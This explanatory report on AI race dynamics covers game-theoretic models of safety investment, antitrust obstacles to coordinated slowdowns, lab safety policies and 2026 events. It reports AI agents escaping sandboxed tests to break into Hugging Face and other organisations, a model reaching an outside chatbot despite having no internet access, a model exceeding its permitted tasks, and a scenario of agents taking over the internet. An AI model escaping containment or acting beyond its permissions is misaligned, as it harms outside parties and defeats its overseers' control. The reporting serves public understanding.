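A law firm that uses an AI model to check contracts will soon notice if the model invents clauses, and will be furious if the model shows one client's files to another. If several companies sell similar models, the firm can switch, so the companies compete to prevent these failures. Mark Zuckerberg, who runs Meta, made this argument in September 2026 when other executives called for a slowdown. Clubic's *Les géants de l’IA veulent ralentir* reports his view that laboratories have a strong incentive to correct their models' behaviour because consumers will never buy a dangerous product.

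*Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) formally models a market in which one provider supplies an AI model to several competing businesses, such as travel agencies whose chatbots might give customers bad legal advice about cancellations. These accidents cost an agency money, so an agency gains an advantage over its competitors by training its chatbot to cause fewer of them. Competition generally leads the agencies to spend more on safety than would maximise the industry's total profit. The provider may spend too little, because its fees capture only part of the agencies' gain from a safer AI model. The paper leaves out catastrophic risks, and in its basic model the businesses that use the AI bear the full cost of every accident.

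Many of the dangers in this dispute are instead externalities, which harm someone other than the customer, as when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. The law firm may even prefer a model that would help a stranger design a virus, if the safeguard that prevents this also blocks some harmless questions. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) adds that companies have less incentive to prevent harm that is delayed, widely spread or hard to trace.

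Customers also can't reward safety that they can't verify. Suppose a thorough testing programme costs a company $10 per customer, and each customer would pay $16 for it if they were sure it existed. If they believe only half of the companies that claim to have one, they will pay about $8. An honest company then loses $2 per customer, while a dishonest one gains $8. Honest companies give up testing, and customers become more suspicious. The economist George Akerlof described this problem in 1970 using the market for second-hand cars. A trustworthy audit would solve this problem, but it wouldn't make customers care about harm to people who aren't customers.

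### A race with a safety level

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, modelled what happens when precautions slow a developer down. Their model works like this:

1. Each of *n* teams has a capability *c*, which is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and a maximum, *µ*.
2. Each team chooses a safety level *s*, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety).
3. A team's score is *c* − *s*, and the team with the highest score builds the first powerful AI.
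4. The winner's AI works with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*. The losers' safety levels don't matter.
5. A team gets 1 if its own AI works and 0 if there is a disaster. If a rival's AI works, it gets 1 − *e*, where *e* is its enmity towards the rival. At *e* = 0 it doesn't care who wins. At *e* = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

When two teams know each other's capabilities and the leader is ahead by *D*, the second team can expect a payoff of *s*(1 − *e*) if it lets the leader win, where *s* is the leader's safety level. To win, it must cut its own safety to just below *s* − *D*, which gives it an expected payoff of about *s* − *D*. It will let the leader win as long as *s*(1 − *e*) is at least *s* − *D*, which means that *s* is no more than *D*/*e*. The leader therefore chooses a safety level of *D*/*e*, or 1 if *D*/*e* is larger than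 1.

With a lead of 0.2 and enmity of 1, the leader's safety level is 20%, so there is an 80% chance of disaster. If enmity is 0.5, safety rises to 40%. The second team can then expect a payoff of 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2 if it holds back, and also 0.2 if it overtakes the leader, so it gains nothing by reducing safety to get ahead. The smaller the lead, the less cautious the leader can be without being overtaken. If the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, as Amodei says, none of them can be very cautious without risking its lead.

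The table shows the chance of disaster under the paper's formulas when *µ* is 2. At that value, the largest possible capability gap between teams is twice what a team gains by dropping every precaution.

| Teams | Enmity | Nobody knows any team's capability | Each team knows only its own | Every team knows all of them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 2 | 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
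| 5 | 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |
| 5 | 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

More enmity makes the race more dangerous, and adding teams usually does too. Armstrong and colleagues were surprised to find that more information also increases the danger. A team that knows a rival is just behind it will cut its precautions, whereas a team that knows nothing can't tell whether cutting them would change the result. But if each team knows only its own capability and *µ* is large, adding teams can reduce the danger, because only weak teams gamble and the best of many teams is rarely weak. And when both enmity and *µ* are low, it can be safer for teams to know everyone's capabilities than to know only their own.

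The model helps show which facts about a race matter, but its percentages are not forecasts, since nobody can measure the enmity between OpenAI and Anthropic on a scale from 0 to 1. Its results also depend on assumptions that may not hold for AI companies.

### Does safety always cost speed?

Some safety work improves the product. In 2022 OpenAI reported that people preferred the answers of a small model trained on human feedback to those of GPT-3, which was more than 100 times as large. The training also made the model more truthful and less likely to produce abusive text. A company in a race has good reason to do such work. But holding back a finished model for two months of tests delays its release whatever the tests find, and the race model describes that kind of safety well.

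The model also assumes that customers don't punish a careless team. *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (2020) uses a race in which teams share a market in proportion to their speed, but an unsafe team may be found out and earn nothing. If ignoring safety doubles a team's speed, an unsafe team with one safe rival would take two-thirds of the market instead of half. If its chance of being found out is *p*, it can expect (1 − *p*) × ⅔ of the market, which is less than half whenever *p* is above 25%. Even without a regulator, the threat of exposure can therefore deter a company from ignoring safety, as long as customers are likely to learn of the carelessness and object to it.

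### How much does a small lead decide?

In the original model, the team with the highest score always wins, however small its lead. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, information, and risk in international technology races*, added luck. They wrote about states, but the mathematics is the same for companies. If two competitors have scores *k*₁ and *k*₂, the first wins with probability

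*e*^(*mk*₁) / (*e*^(*mk*₁) + *e*^(*mk*₂)),

where *e* is now the mathematical constant 2.718 and *m* measures how decisive a lead is. A lead of 0.2 gives the first competitor a 55% chance of winning when *m* is 1, 77% when *m* is 6 and 98% when *m* is 20.

Races are usually more dangerous when *m* is high, because cutting a few precautions then greatly improves a competitor's chance of winning. Emery-Xu and colleagues also qualify the earlier warning about information. Competitors who learn one another's capabilities may find that they are close and cut precautions, or that they are far apart and feel less pressure to do so. In the case the researchers plot, public knowledge is more dangerous than private knowledge only when *m* is above about 6. Aschenbrenner's belief that a few months' lead could decide a war implies a high *m*. Patel expects many competitors with similar models, which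 fits a lower *m*, so someone who agrees with him has less reason to fear openness.

Another of their changes makes the race look worse. In the original model only the winner can cause a disaster, but a laboratory in second place also runs dangerous tests. When the loser's precautions matter too, each competitor's own caution protects it less, so each chooses to be less cautious.

### More laboratories, and one that slows down

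*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) considers firms that must divide scarce resources between speed and safety. When the same total resources are spread over more firms, the firms put a larger share into speed. Above a critical market size, they keep racing even though reaching AGI has a negative expected value. Mergers, limits on resources, or a cautious public laboratory that joins the race can help in some circumstances.

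Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, separates two reasons for racing. A laboratory that finishes a month earlier has a better chance of winning a commercial prize. It also ignores most of the danger its speed creates, because a catastrophe would destroy its rivals' businesses as well as its own. In Gan's model, a racing laboratory accepts another month of delay only if this reduces the total hazard by at least

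*Nr* + *κ*(*N* − 1)*π*.

Here *N* is the number of laboratories, *r* is the monthly discount rate, *κ* is how strongly finishing early improves the odds of winning, and *π* is the prize's share of everything at stake. With three laboratories, *r* = 0.25%, *κ* = 0.075 and *π* = 0.5, the threshold is 0.75% + 7.5%, or about 8.3%. If a rule slows every laboratory equally, nobody loses ground to a rival, so a month of delay is worthwhile if it reduces the hazard by as little as 0.25%.

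Gan applies this to a scenario from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. The scenario starts with AI that can automate the engineering of AI systems and ends with AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. Three racing laboratories get from one to the other in 18 months, with a 75% chance of catastrophe. A rule applying to all three would lengthen this to 69 months and cut the chance to 6%. If only one laboratory slowed to that pace, its rivals would slow much less, and the risk would fall only to 57%. Making every laboratory spend 25% of its computing power on safety, up from 5%, would leave the risk at 54%, partly because they would race faster. If the chance of catastrophe at full speed were 25%, a common rule would still cut it to about 4%.

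The direction of these results is easier to believe than their size. Gan chose the strength of the contest to make the laboratories race at the assumed speed, so the model can't show that the contest is why real laboratories race. The model also leaves out what laboratories earn from customers during the race. The common rule that gives the 6% figure would allow only 0.06% of computing power for research that makes models more capable, which would nearly halt that research.

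Gan also finds that if every laboratory published its discoveries immediately, none could get ahead and all would slow to the coordinated pace. In practice, laboratories publish late and leave things out, and foreign rivals can read what they publish. The catastrophe in the model is a loss of control, so this result doesn't include the help published discoveries would give terrorists.

### What rivalry can contribute

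The race models mostly treat rivals as a source of pressure, but rivals may also try different methods, so a flaw in one company's approach doesn't affect every AI model in use. *AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) finds that a race to the bottom becomes more likely as companies' technologies become more alike. Having several laboratories is therefore less of an advantage if they train similar models in similar ways. The paper also finds that competition can slow companies down, because each may wait to learn from another's experiments.

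Rivals can also look for one another's mistakes. Since 2014 a Google team called Project Zero has searched for security flaws in software, including products made by Apple and Microsoft. It usually gives the maker 90 days to fix a flaw before publishing the details. Any AI company would like to prove that a competitor's safeguards don't work, and it would have the experts to do it. But rivals don't always find faults or report them. Volkswagen cheated on diesel emissions tests for years before university researchers, a non-profit and regulators, rather than other carmakers, exposed it in 2014 and 2015.

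Staff can leave too. A researcher who thinks one laboratory is reckless can take her skills to another, which gives laboratories that struggle to hire a reason to be careful. Under a single state project, she could not do the same work elsewhere in the country, and secrecy laws might stop her from explaining why she left. Even when she can move to a competitor, her departure may make the reckless laboratory worse, because the colleagues who stay are likely to be less worried. Some who leave don't want to work for a competitor. The Indian Express' *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions* reports that Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 partly because people building AI believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade.

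### When rivals can hold back together

The table gives one laboratory's profit in billions of dollars, depending on what it and its only rival do. The rival faces the same choices.

| | The rival is careful | The rival rushes |
|---|---|---|
| The laboratory is careful | 10 | 2 |
| The laboratory rushes | 12 | 6 |

Each company earns more by rushing, whatever its rival does, so both rush and earn 6, although each would earn 10 if both were careful. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) describes the same trap, in which every company invests less in safety than it would like, yet all keep roughly the same positions in the race.

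Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019), in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, identify five conditions that make cooperation more likely. Four of them correspond to numbers in the table:

- Companies gain more when all of them are careful (the 10 is higher).
- They lose more when all of them rush (the 6 is lower).
- A company that is careful alone loses less (the 2 is higher).
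- A company that rushes alone gains less (the 12 is lower).

The fifth is trust, each company's confidence that the others will be careful. Suppose customers leave a laboratory that rushes when a careful one is available, cutting its payoff from 12 to 8. Being careful is then the better choice if the laboratory thinks its rival is more than 67% likely to be careful. If government contracts also reward caution, raising the payoff for being careful while a rival rushes from 2 to 4, the threshold falls to 50%. Askell and her co-authors suggest that companies work together on shared safety problems, correct false beliefs about one another, and accept more outside oversight.

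Fear can also lead companies to cooperate. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), two companies keep adjusting their speed while safety research advances at a fixed rate. Both risk losing all their future profits once the more advanced one gets ahead of what safety research can handle. They race if the risk is low, but if it is high, the leader eventually pauses until safety research or its rival catches up. At intermediate levels either outcome is possible, depending on what each company expects the other to do. Companies might therefore slow down without a law, but only when the danger to their own profits is large, since the companies in the model give no weight to anyone else's losses.

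Each company must also be able to see what the other is doing. *Racing to Ruin* (2026), by the same economists, assumes that a company that stops can't start again. If each company learns immediately when the other stops, both stop by a definite point. If the news travels too slowly, both may keep going until disaster is certain, and with too little trust they always do. With moderate trust, slightly faster news can make things worse, because each company would rather wait for proof that its rival has stopped than stop first.

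*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), an experiment with human players, gives these theories some support. Players responded to their opponents' latest moves, and those who were behind were more likely to choose unsafe development. Players in a game risk far less than a company's executives do, but the result suggests that regulators should watch laboratories that have fallen behind as closely as the leader.

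Evaluators inside each laboratory could provide the necessary evidence if rivals were allowed to see some of their findings. The White House Accord doesn't require companies to publish their audit results, as Gan notes, so it gives rivals little reassurance.

### Why an agreed slowdown may be illegal

Laboratories that trusted each other completely might still break the law by agreeing to slow down. The Sherman Act of 1890 forbids agreements between competitors that unreasonably restrain trade, and limiting output is a standard example. Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements* warns that a court could see a slowdown as a restriction on output or innovation. John Bergmayer of the campaign group Public Knowledge told Clubic that antitrust economists look first at whether an agreement reduces output, not at the reason companies give for it.

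Good intentions have failed as an antitrust defence before. The National Society of Professional Engineers once barred its members from competing on price, arguing that cheap engineering would endanger the public. In 1978 the US Supreme Court rejected this argument, holding that companies can't justify an agreement by claiming that competition itself is harmful. A laboratory defending an agreement with its rivals would have to make nearly the same claim about the AI race. David Lawrence, a former policy director of the Justice Department's antitrust division, is more optimistic, arguing that agreements to prevent a catastrophe ultimately increase output and that existing law protects them.

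There are good reasons for the ban. European carmakers that had worked together on cleaner diesel engines also agreed not to clean exhaust gases any better than the law required, and the European Commission fined them about $1 billion. If AI companies could meet in private to set a common level of safety, they might choose a low one.

The law is more permissive about sharing safety information. In 2014 the US antitrust agencies said that companies could generally exchange technical details of cyber threats. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* describes this policy as a useful template for AI but notes that it doesn't clearly cover agreements about the pace of development or release dates. Two laboratories could probably share a test for whether a model helps to design viruses, but agreeing that neither would train a larger model before June would be much riskier. The National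 Cooperative Research and Production Act also partially protects some joint research and standard-setting.

In September 2026, Amodei asked the government for a "narrow waiver" for certain safety conversations. OpenAI's chief lobbyist said his company didn't need one to discuss safety with Anthropic and Google. Federal Trade Commission chair Andrew Ferguson said that "regulation plus antitrust exemption sure sounds like moat-digging", meaning that the companies wanted protection from new competitors. By October, AI companies had asked both Congress and regulators for a broad exemption, according to *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* (Koenig, 2026).

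Private lawsuits are another risk. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI, and Google face antitrust lawsuit* reports that four subscribers have sued the companies over an alleged agreement to slow down, which they say makes their subscriptions less valuable. The subscribers accept that AI development should slow for safety, but object to the companies arranging it among themselves.

The government could make coordination lawful in several ways. The Defense Production Act lets companies make voluntary agreements under official supervision, with a defence against antitrust claims, and in 2020 the government used this power to coordinate the supply of medical equipment. It is unclear whether a slowdown in AI would qualify. Congress could instead pass a law limiting AI development. Companies may lawfully lobby together for such a law, and obeying it would not be a conspiracy. It would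 also bind companies that did not want to slow down.

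## What the laboratories have done under competition

Because an agreement to slow down might break antitrust law, each AI laboratory has mostly had to decide alone how much speed to give up for safety. In 2025 and 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI both changed their safety policies so that they could relax their precautions if a competitor was careless. Both also held back valuable models when no regulator had told them to.

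### Safety policies that mention rivals

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which dates from September 2023, sets out the safeguards the company wants in place as its models become more dangerous. PC Gamer quotes an early statement that the policy "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training" if safety work falls behind. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) still described the policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy models that could cause a catastrophe unless safeguards kept the risk acceptable.

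Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), which took effect on 24 February, no longer requires the company to pause if it lacks a significant lead over its competitors. In July, *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) still included an appendix called "Commitments Related to Competitors".

Anthropic gave competition as its main reason for changing its policy. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the company argued that if it slowed down alone, less responsible developers could take the lead, and it would lose its ability to do safety research. It also said the old policy gave it a reason not to declare that a model had reached a danger threshold, because doing so could trigger expensive safeguards or even a pause. That incentive would exist without any rivals, although competition makes a pause more damaging to the company.

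*Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, by thezvi, reports that many outsiders thought Anthropic had broken its word. A promise to pause is most useful when pausing would put a company at a disadvantage, and Anthropic dropped its promise because pausing had come to do so. But its conduct that spring was more cautious than its new policy required. *Same Song, New Ticker*, from the sceptical newsletter Tech Trenches, reports Amodei's later statement that Anthropic held Mythos back from February to June and probably gave up much of a lead of several months. By that account, the delay began in the same month that Anthropic dropped its pledge. Because no rule required such delays any longer, outsiders had to trust the executives to choose them.

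OpenAI's equivalent document is its Preparedness Framework. In the April 2025 revision, OpenAI wrote that it might adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI said it would first confirm that the risks had changed, announce the adjustment publicly and check that it didn't meaningfully increase the chance of severe harm. It also said it would keep its own safeguards more protective than the other developer's. Fortune (2025) reported criticism of the clause.

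Suppose OpenAI's safeguards block 99% of attempts to misuse a model, and a rival releases a similar model whose safeguards block only 60%. OpenAI could then block 61% and still be more protective than the rival. The check on severe harm ought to prevent such a large drop, but OpenAI does the checking, and it could argue that criminals would use the rival's model anyway. If every laboratory had this clause, one careless release could lower standards across the industry.

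It is unclear whether the clause has survived. In August 2026 OpenAI said it was rewriting the framework, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*. OpenAI still applied the 2025 version in *Path to Astra*, published on 1 September. Four weeks later, it was still working on a framework for its newer practices, according to its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*. It doesn't appear to have published a replacement or announced any adjustment under the clause by early December.

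Both companies also keep separate documents for legal compliance. OpenAI (2026) published one in May for California and EU law, and noted that its Preparedness Framework includes internal practices that go beyond current legal requirements. Some of the promises outsiders care about most may therefore be in the documents a company can most easily change.

### The Hugging Face incident and the pauses

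In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test without their usual safeguards escaped a closed test environment and broke into Hugging Face's systems. Hugging Face noticed the intrusion and disclosed it on 16 July. OpenAI traced the attack to its own agents four days later and then admitted it publicly.

The table lists the main delays of 2026 and their most likely causes.

| Delay | Length | Most likely cause |
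|---|---|---|
| Anthropic withheld Mythos from general release | About four months | The model's skill at finding software flaws |
| OpenAI paused some training in August and held back its largest planned run | Two weeks for the training, until 28 August for the run | The Hugging Face incident and a worrying test result |
| Anthropic stopped outside cyber evaluations and its riskier training environments in August | Several weeks | Break-ins by its own models during tests |
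| Meta delayed a Muse model | Unclear | Safety and security, according to Zuckerberg |
| OpenAI paused training of its most capable models in September | About a week | Another escape |
| OpenAI shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra | Still on hold in mid-November | Poor results in internal tests |
| Anthropic postponed training its next model in November | At least six weeks | Disputed |

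The August delays at OpenAI had two causes. On 7 August the company said it couldn't rule out that Astra, a forthcoming model, had "critical" cyber capabilities. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that the Preparedness Framework then required OpenAI to slow development until it had the right safeguards. Astra had played no part in the Hugging Face attack, so this rule would have applied even if the attack had never happened. This is the clearest case of a laboratory's written policy slowing it down, though not by much. OpenAI began releasing Astra on 3 September, 27 days after the warning.

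OpenAI's new precautions include monitoring that requires about 20% more computing, according to Constantin (2026) in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*. Amelia Glaese, a vice president at OpenAI, said that staff could not proceed with the affected work until it met the new requirements, according to Business Today's *OpenAI to tighten AI safety rules after AI agents hacked startup*.

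A less flattering explanation is that OpenAI was short of computing power. Siddiqui (2026) reports in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* that in September the company stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 ChatGPT Pro plan because people were using Astra so heavily. A company in that position gives up less by pausing training, since it can use some of the chips to serve customers. But the shortage can't explain the August pause, which came before Astra's release.

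In September an OpenAI model that was supposed to be training without internet access reached an outside chatbot. UA.News' *OpenAI resumes AI training without internet access* gives the date as 2 September, while other reports give 20 September. If the earlier date is right, OpenAI waited about three weeks before pausing training. It resumed on 1 October with its most capable models cut off from the internet during training.

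OpenAI also had its own agents look for other ways out. They found flaws in almost every service that still had an outside connection, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks*. On 23 October two independent evaluators, METR and Redwood Research, said they had found several more flaws in OpenAI's internal system. If those flaws existed on 1 October, OpenAI may have restarted too early, although cutting off the internet would have made them less dangerous.

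With GPT-6.1 Astra, by contrast, OpenAI held back a product it could have sold. In internal tests, the model didn't reliably stay within the tasks it had permission to do. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) confirmed in November that the company was holding the model back until it met safety standards. Customers probably had some influence on the decision. A firm that asks an agent to organize its invoices doesn't want the agent to pay them without permission, so the fault might have hurt sales as well as being dangerous. The delay is good evidence that competition permits caution about faults buyers would notice, but weaker evidence that it permits caution about faults that would only hurt people other than the buyers.

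Anthropic's August pause followed the discovery that its own models had broken into real organisations' systems during tests. Anthropic announced this after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face incident, which may have led Anthropic to look harder at its own records. If so, OpenAI's accident made Anthropic safer. A secret state project would be less likely to share such a warning.

The main public evidence for Meta's delay is Zuckerberg's account in September, when he was arguing that the industry didn't need a common slowdown. The delay supported his argument, so he had a good reason to mention it.

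### A promise that a rival matched

When Amodei offered in September to let outside evaluators work inside Anthropic, Altman said within hours that OpenAI would do the same. No customer or regulator had required it, so OpenAI was probably responding to Anthropic's example and to alarm over the July attack. Amodei says he tries to encourage such copying by asking new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's practices attracted them. After a few recruits have done this, he says, the other companies become much more interested in the practice.

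thezvi writes that both companies have let evaluators in but have not given them the full access of an employee, partly to protect trade secrets. Competition therefore seems to have helped produce the promise and then given both companies a reason to keep only part of it.

Even partial access has been useful. METR studied Anthropic's internal data and interviewed its staff. It estimated that the models' ability to do well-specified tasks was improving about twice as fast as a year earlier, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. METR thought much of the increase came from AI helping with the work. Outsiders could not easily have learned this from the models Anthropic sells.

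### Staff who objected

Jacob Coxon, who had done research at OpenAI and Anthropic for three years, resigned from Anthropic on 8 September. He accused both companies of being too focused on beating each other, as PBS's *Anthropic researcher's resignation sends warning about the dangers of AI development* (2026) reports. He left two months before his shares would have vested, and told Axios (*Scoop*, 2026) that he no longer had anything to gain by raising Anthropic's value. His post had over 115 million views within about a day.

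Giving up the shares is strong evidence that Coxon meant what he said, but weaker evidence that he was right about how the companies make decisions, since even a sincere employee may see only part of a large company. Others were also concerned. Ya Libnan carries a report from late November that many employees at OpenAI and Anthropic thought their most powerful internal models were no longer safe to release, and that some wanted to stop training new ones. Amodei confirmed part of that report.

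The Financial Times reported that in July OpenAI disbanded the team that assessed catastrophic risks, but OpenAI says the team still exists (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI preparedness team*). If the newspaper was right, OpenAI disbanded the team in the same month that its agents attacked Hugging Face.

In December 2025 the Future of Life Institute, an outside group that campaigns for limits on AI, gave none of the companies an overall grade above C+. Anthropic and OpenAI received that grade. No company got better than a D for its plans to prevent catastrophic loss of control. The grades depend heavily on what companies publish, so they measure promises better than conduct. They predate Anthropic's weaker policy and the delays of 2026.

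### Asking for limits

In July 2026, senior employees of several leading laboratories signed a letter, "Pacing the Frontier". They acknowledged "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" and asked the government to support a global effort to slow the automation of AI research, according to Huamani (2026), in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI*.

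The chief executives followed within days of Coxon's resignation. On 9 September OpenAI called for mandatory national safety rules. By 11 September Altman had talked to his staff about a joint pause with rival laboratories. On 12 September, in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) asked the whole industry to slow down.

Amodei gave two reasons for changing his mind. The first was that AI had been advancing much faster since the summer because it was helping to build its successors. The second was that a group of agents like the one that attacked Hugging Face could do far more damage if it were more capable. He worried that within 6 to 12 months such a group could take over the entire internet and perhaps cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Neither reason involved Coxon, but the timing suggests public pressure may have influenced when the companies spoke.

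He also said he had not supported a pause in 2023 because the models of that time couldn't act coherently or deceive people to any significant degree, so researchers would have had little to study. He compared studying those models to learning about human psychology from bacteria. By 2026, he thought researchers could learn enough from the models that an extra year or two of safety research could greatly reduce the danger.

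His plan had three steps. Evaluators inside each company would verify what it was doing, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, and governments would then seek agreements with authoritarian states. Anthropic committed only to the first step. He wrote that coordinated slowing would let companies do the necessary safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage".

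The companies kept selling new models despite the requests. Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 ten days after the essay. The release was consistent with Amodei's request, since he had asked for slower progress by everyone rather than a halt by Anthropic, but it also shows that the companies thought they could do little alone.

### Anthropic's delay and its share sale

The largest step since October has been Anthropic's decision to postpone pretraining its next model from November to January. Pretraining is the first and most expensive stage, in which a model acquires its basic abilities. The company wanted better protection for its model weights and better evidence that the model would behave as intended. Amodei announced the delay on 30 November, said that no security incident had prompted it, and promised to extend it if progress by January was unsatisfactory.

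UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026) reports that Anthropic had also moved dozens of engineers from making models more capable to safety and security, and that more than 100 others were following. The company had fixed more than 18,000 internal security flaws. Smaller research projects continued during the delay and will make up for some of the lost time.

Six weeks matters when the leading companies are so close, but it is less impressive given METR's estimate. If Anthropic works at twice last year's pace for 46 weeks and stops entirely for the other six weeks of the year, it still makes as much progress as in 92 weeks at the old pace.

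Tech Trenches suspects that the announcement had more to do with Anthropic's stock. Anthropic went public on 19 November, and Amodei published his essay 11 days later. The company had released improved versions of Fable and Mythos ten days before the listing, so the delay affected a future model, not current sales. Outsiders had not seen the original schedule or any proof that training had stopped.

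But Anthropic had already disclosed in its prospectus of 26 October that it had postponed a new model by more than a month. It also warned investors that safety measures could slow its progress relative to competitors and reduce its revenue. Tech Trenches accepts that a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk, so Anthropic probably did move the date. The listing also didn't require a delay. Investors still bought the shares after reading that safety might reduce their profits, which suggests they either expected the cost to be small or thought a safer company would be worth more.

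Anthropic's share price rose 15.9% on the day of the essay, according to WPXI. A major index was adding Anthropic that day, and funds that follow the index had to buy the shares, so the rise doesn't prove that investors liked the delay. But it suggests that a six-week delay need not lower a company's share price.

### A shared problem or a protected market?

The companies say they face a collective-action problem, while David Sacks and other critics suspect regulatory capture. The same request for regulation can fit both explanations, because a cartel also solves a collective-action problem. Ten cement makers would all earn more if each made less cement, but each is tempted to make more while the others hold back. Their restraint would hurt customers, whereas slower AI development might protect people outside the industry.

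This similarity has already caused the companies trouble. Subscribers suing them over the alleged slowdown cite the July letter as a sign that coordination began months before Amodei's essay. Stan (2026) notes in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* that the complaint relies on the companies' public statements, including Amodei's remark that some coordination would need an antitrust waiver and Altman's statement that OpenAI would not wait for one. But if the companies sincerely wanted public help with a shared problem, they had to describe it publicly, whereas a cartel would normally have tried to keep quiet.

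The details of their proposals are more revealing than the general request. The fixed costs Sacks pointed out give an established company a selfish reason to want compulsory audits. OpenAI's proposal of 30 November for a ceiling on capability would instead stop laboratories at each level until they had proved their safeguards. This would restrain the leaders first and give slower companies time to catch up, though it might still help the leaders if they had the biggest safety teams and passed each test sooner.

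Amodei's proposed speed limit would make every frontier laboratory wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to develop the next one. An equal wait tends to preserve the existing order, which benefits the leader. But Anthropic has also begun waiting 14 days on its own, with exceptions for safety and security work that it defines itself. Waiting 14 days alone while proposing 60 to 90 days for everyone is roughly what we would expect from a company that wants to slow down and fears its rivals. A company that only wanted to look responsible could also wait 14 days, so we can't determine Anthropic's motive from the length of the wait.

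Anthropic's position on whether federal rules should displace other laws is mixed. Amodei wants companies to remain liable for harm even if they obey federal safety rules, and wants states to be free to pass stricter rules in most areas. Both would be expensive for Anthropic, and a company seeking protection would be unlikely to ask for either. But the draft bill Anthropic circulated a month earlier would have overridden some state rules.

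Better evidence would come from a choice in which safety and protection from competitors conflict. Congress could offer a bill that put strict duties and high penalties on the largest laboratories and exempted everyone else. A company worried mainly about an unsafe race should support most of it, while one seeking protection from newcomers should lobby to extend the requirements to them. Publishing the embedded evaluators' findings, with only real secrets removed, would be another good test, because it would help rivals and the public check whether a company had slowed down but would not keep competitors out.

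## How governments have used their power over AI companies

In 2026 the US government twice used strong powers against Anthropic, neither time under a law written for AI. In late February it tried to cut the company off from all federal work and from every military contractor. In June it took two of the company's models offline for about 18 days.

### Two restrictions in a contract

American defence and intelligence agencies began using Anthropic's Claude in 2024. By the summer of 2025 the company had a top-secret clearance and an agreement with the Department of War worth up to $200 million. Anthropic's usage policy for the military allowed offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence, but banned mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which a weapon selects and kills people without a human decision.

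That autumn the department told Anthropic to drop every restriction and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept these two, according to the *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) from the US District Court for the Northern District of California. Amodei argued that Claude wasn't yet reliable enough to decide whom to kill, and that Congress hadn't written surveillance law with AI in mind. For example, an agency may be able to buy location records from a data broker. A team of analysts could use them to follow a few hundred people, but an AI system could compile a file on every adult in the country.

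The restrictions were only promises in a contract. Anthropic couldn't see what the department typed into Claude, and couldn't change or switch off a model once the department had it.

On 24 February the secretary of war, Pete Hegseth, gave Amodei three days to agree. If Anthropic refused, Hegseth would declare it a supply-chain risk, or he might use the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without the restrictions. He was threatening to treat the company either as a danger to national security or as essential.

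Anthropic refused. On 27 February President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products. About an hour later Hegseth announced that no company doing business with the military could do any business with Anthropic. Taken literally, this meant Amazon, which sells cloud computing to both the military and Anthropic, would have to drop one of them.

The formal designation followed on 3 March. It relied on a four-page memo in which Emil Michael, an under secretary, called Anthropic hostile. The next day, Michael emailed Amodei about a new contract and wrote, "I think we are very close here."

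### Should a supplier have a veto?

The department's main argument is that armed forces can't make plans that depend on a supplier's consent. Suppose a swarm of drones attacks an American base at night, faster than people can respond, and the base's defences run on Claude. An officer might not know whether letting the system also fire at the people launching the drones counts as lethal autonomous warfare. If the officer has to ask Anthropic, the department argues, a company executive has entered the chain of command. Michael says that at a meeting in December 2025, Anthropic's leaders told the department to call them in real time if it needed an exception. Judge Rita Lin found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any role in operations beyond its usage policy.

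Even a simple rule can leave the supplier with a lot of discretion. Palmer Luckey points out that a ban on targeting innocent civilians requires somebody to decide who counts as a civilian. Thayer (2026) makes a similar argument in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, written for the America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to Trump. He thinks the court gave too little weight to the uncertainty a commander faces when a vital supplier reserves control over lawful uses.

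Dean Ball's answer was that the department could have cancelled the contract. The podcaster Rob Wiblin agrees. In *Are Anthropic and its supporters hypocritical, naive, and anti-democratic?* (2026), he accepts that the department had a reasonable ground for finding another supplier, but gives several reasons why it should not have punished Anthropic:

- Democracy requires that elected leaders decide military policy. It does not require private companies to supply whatever those leaders want, on the leaders' terms.
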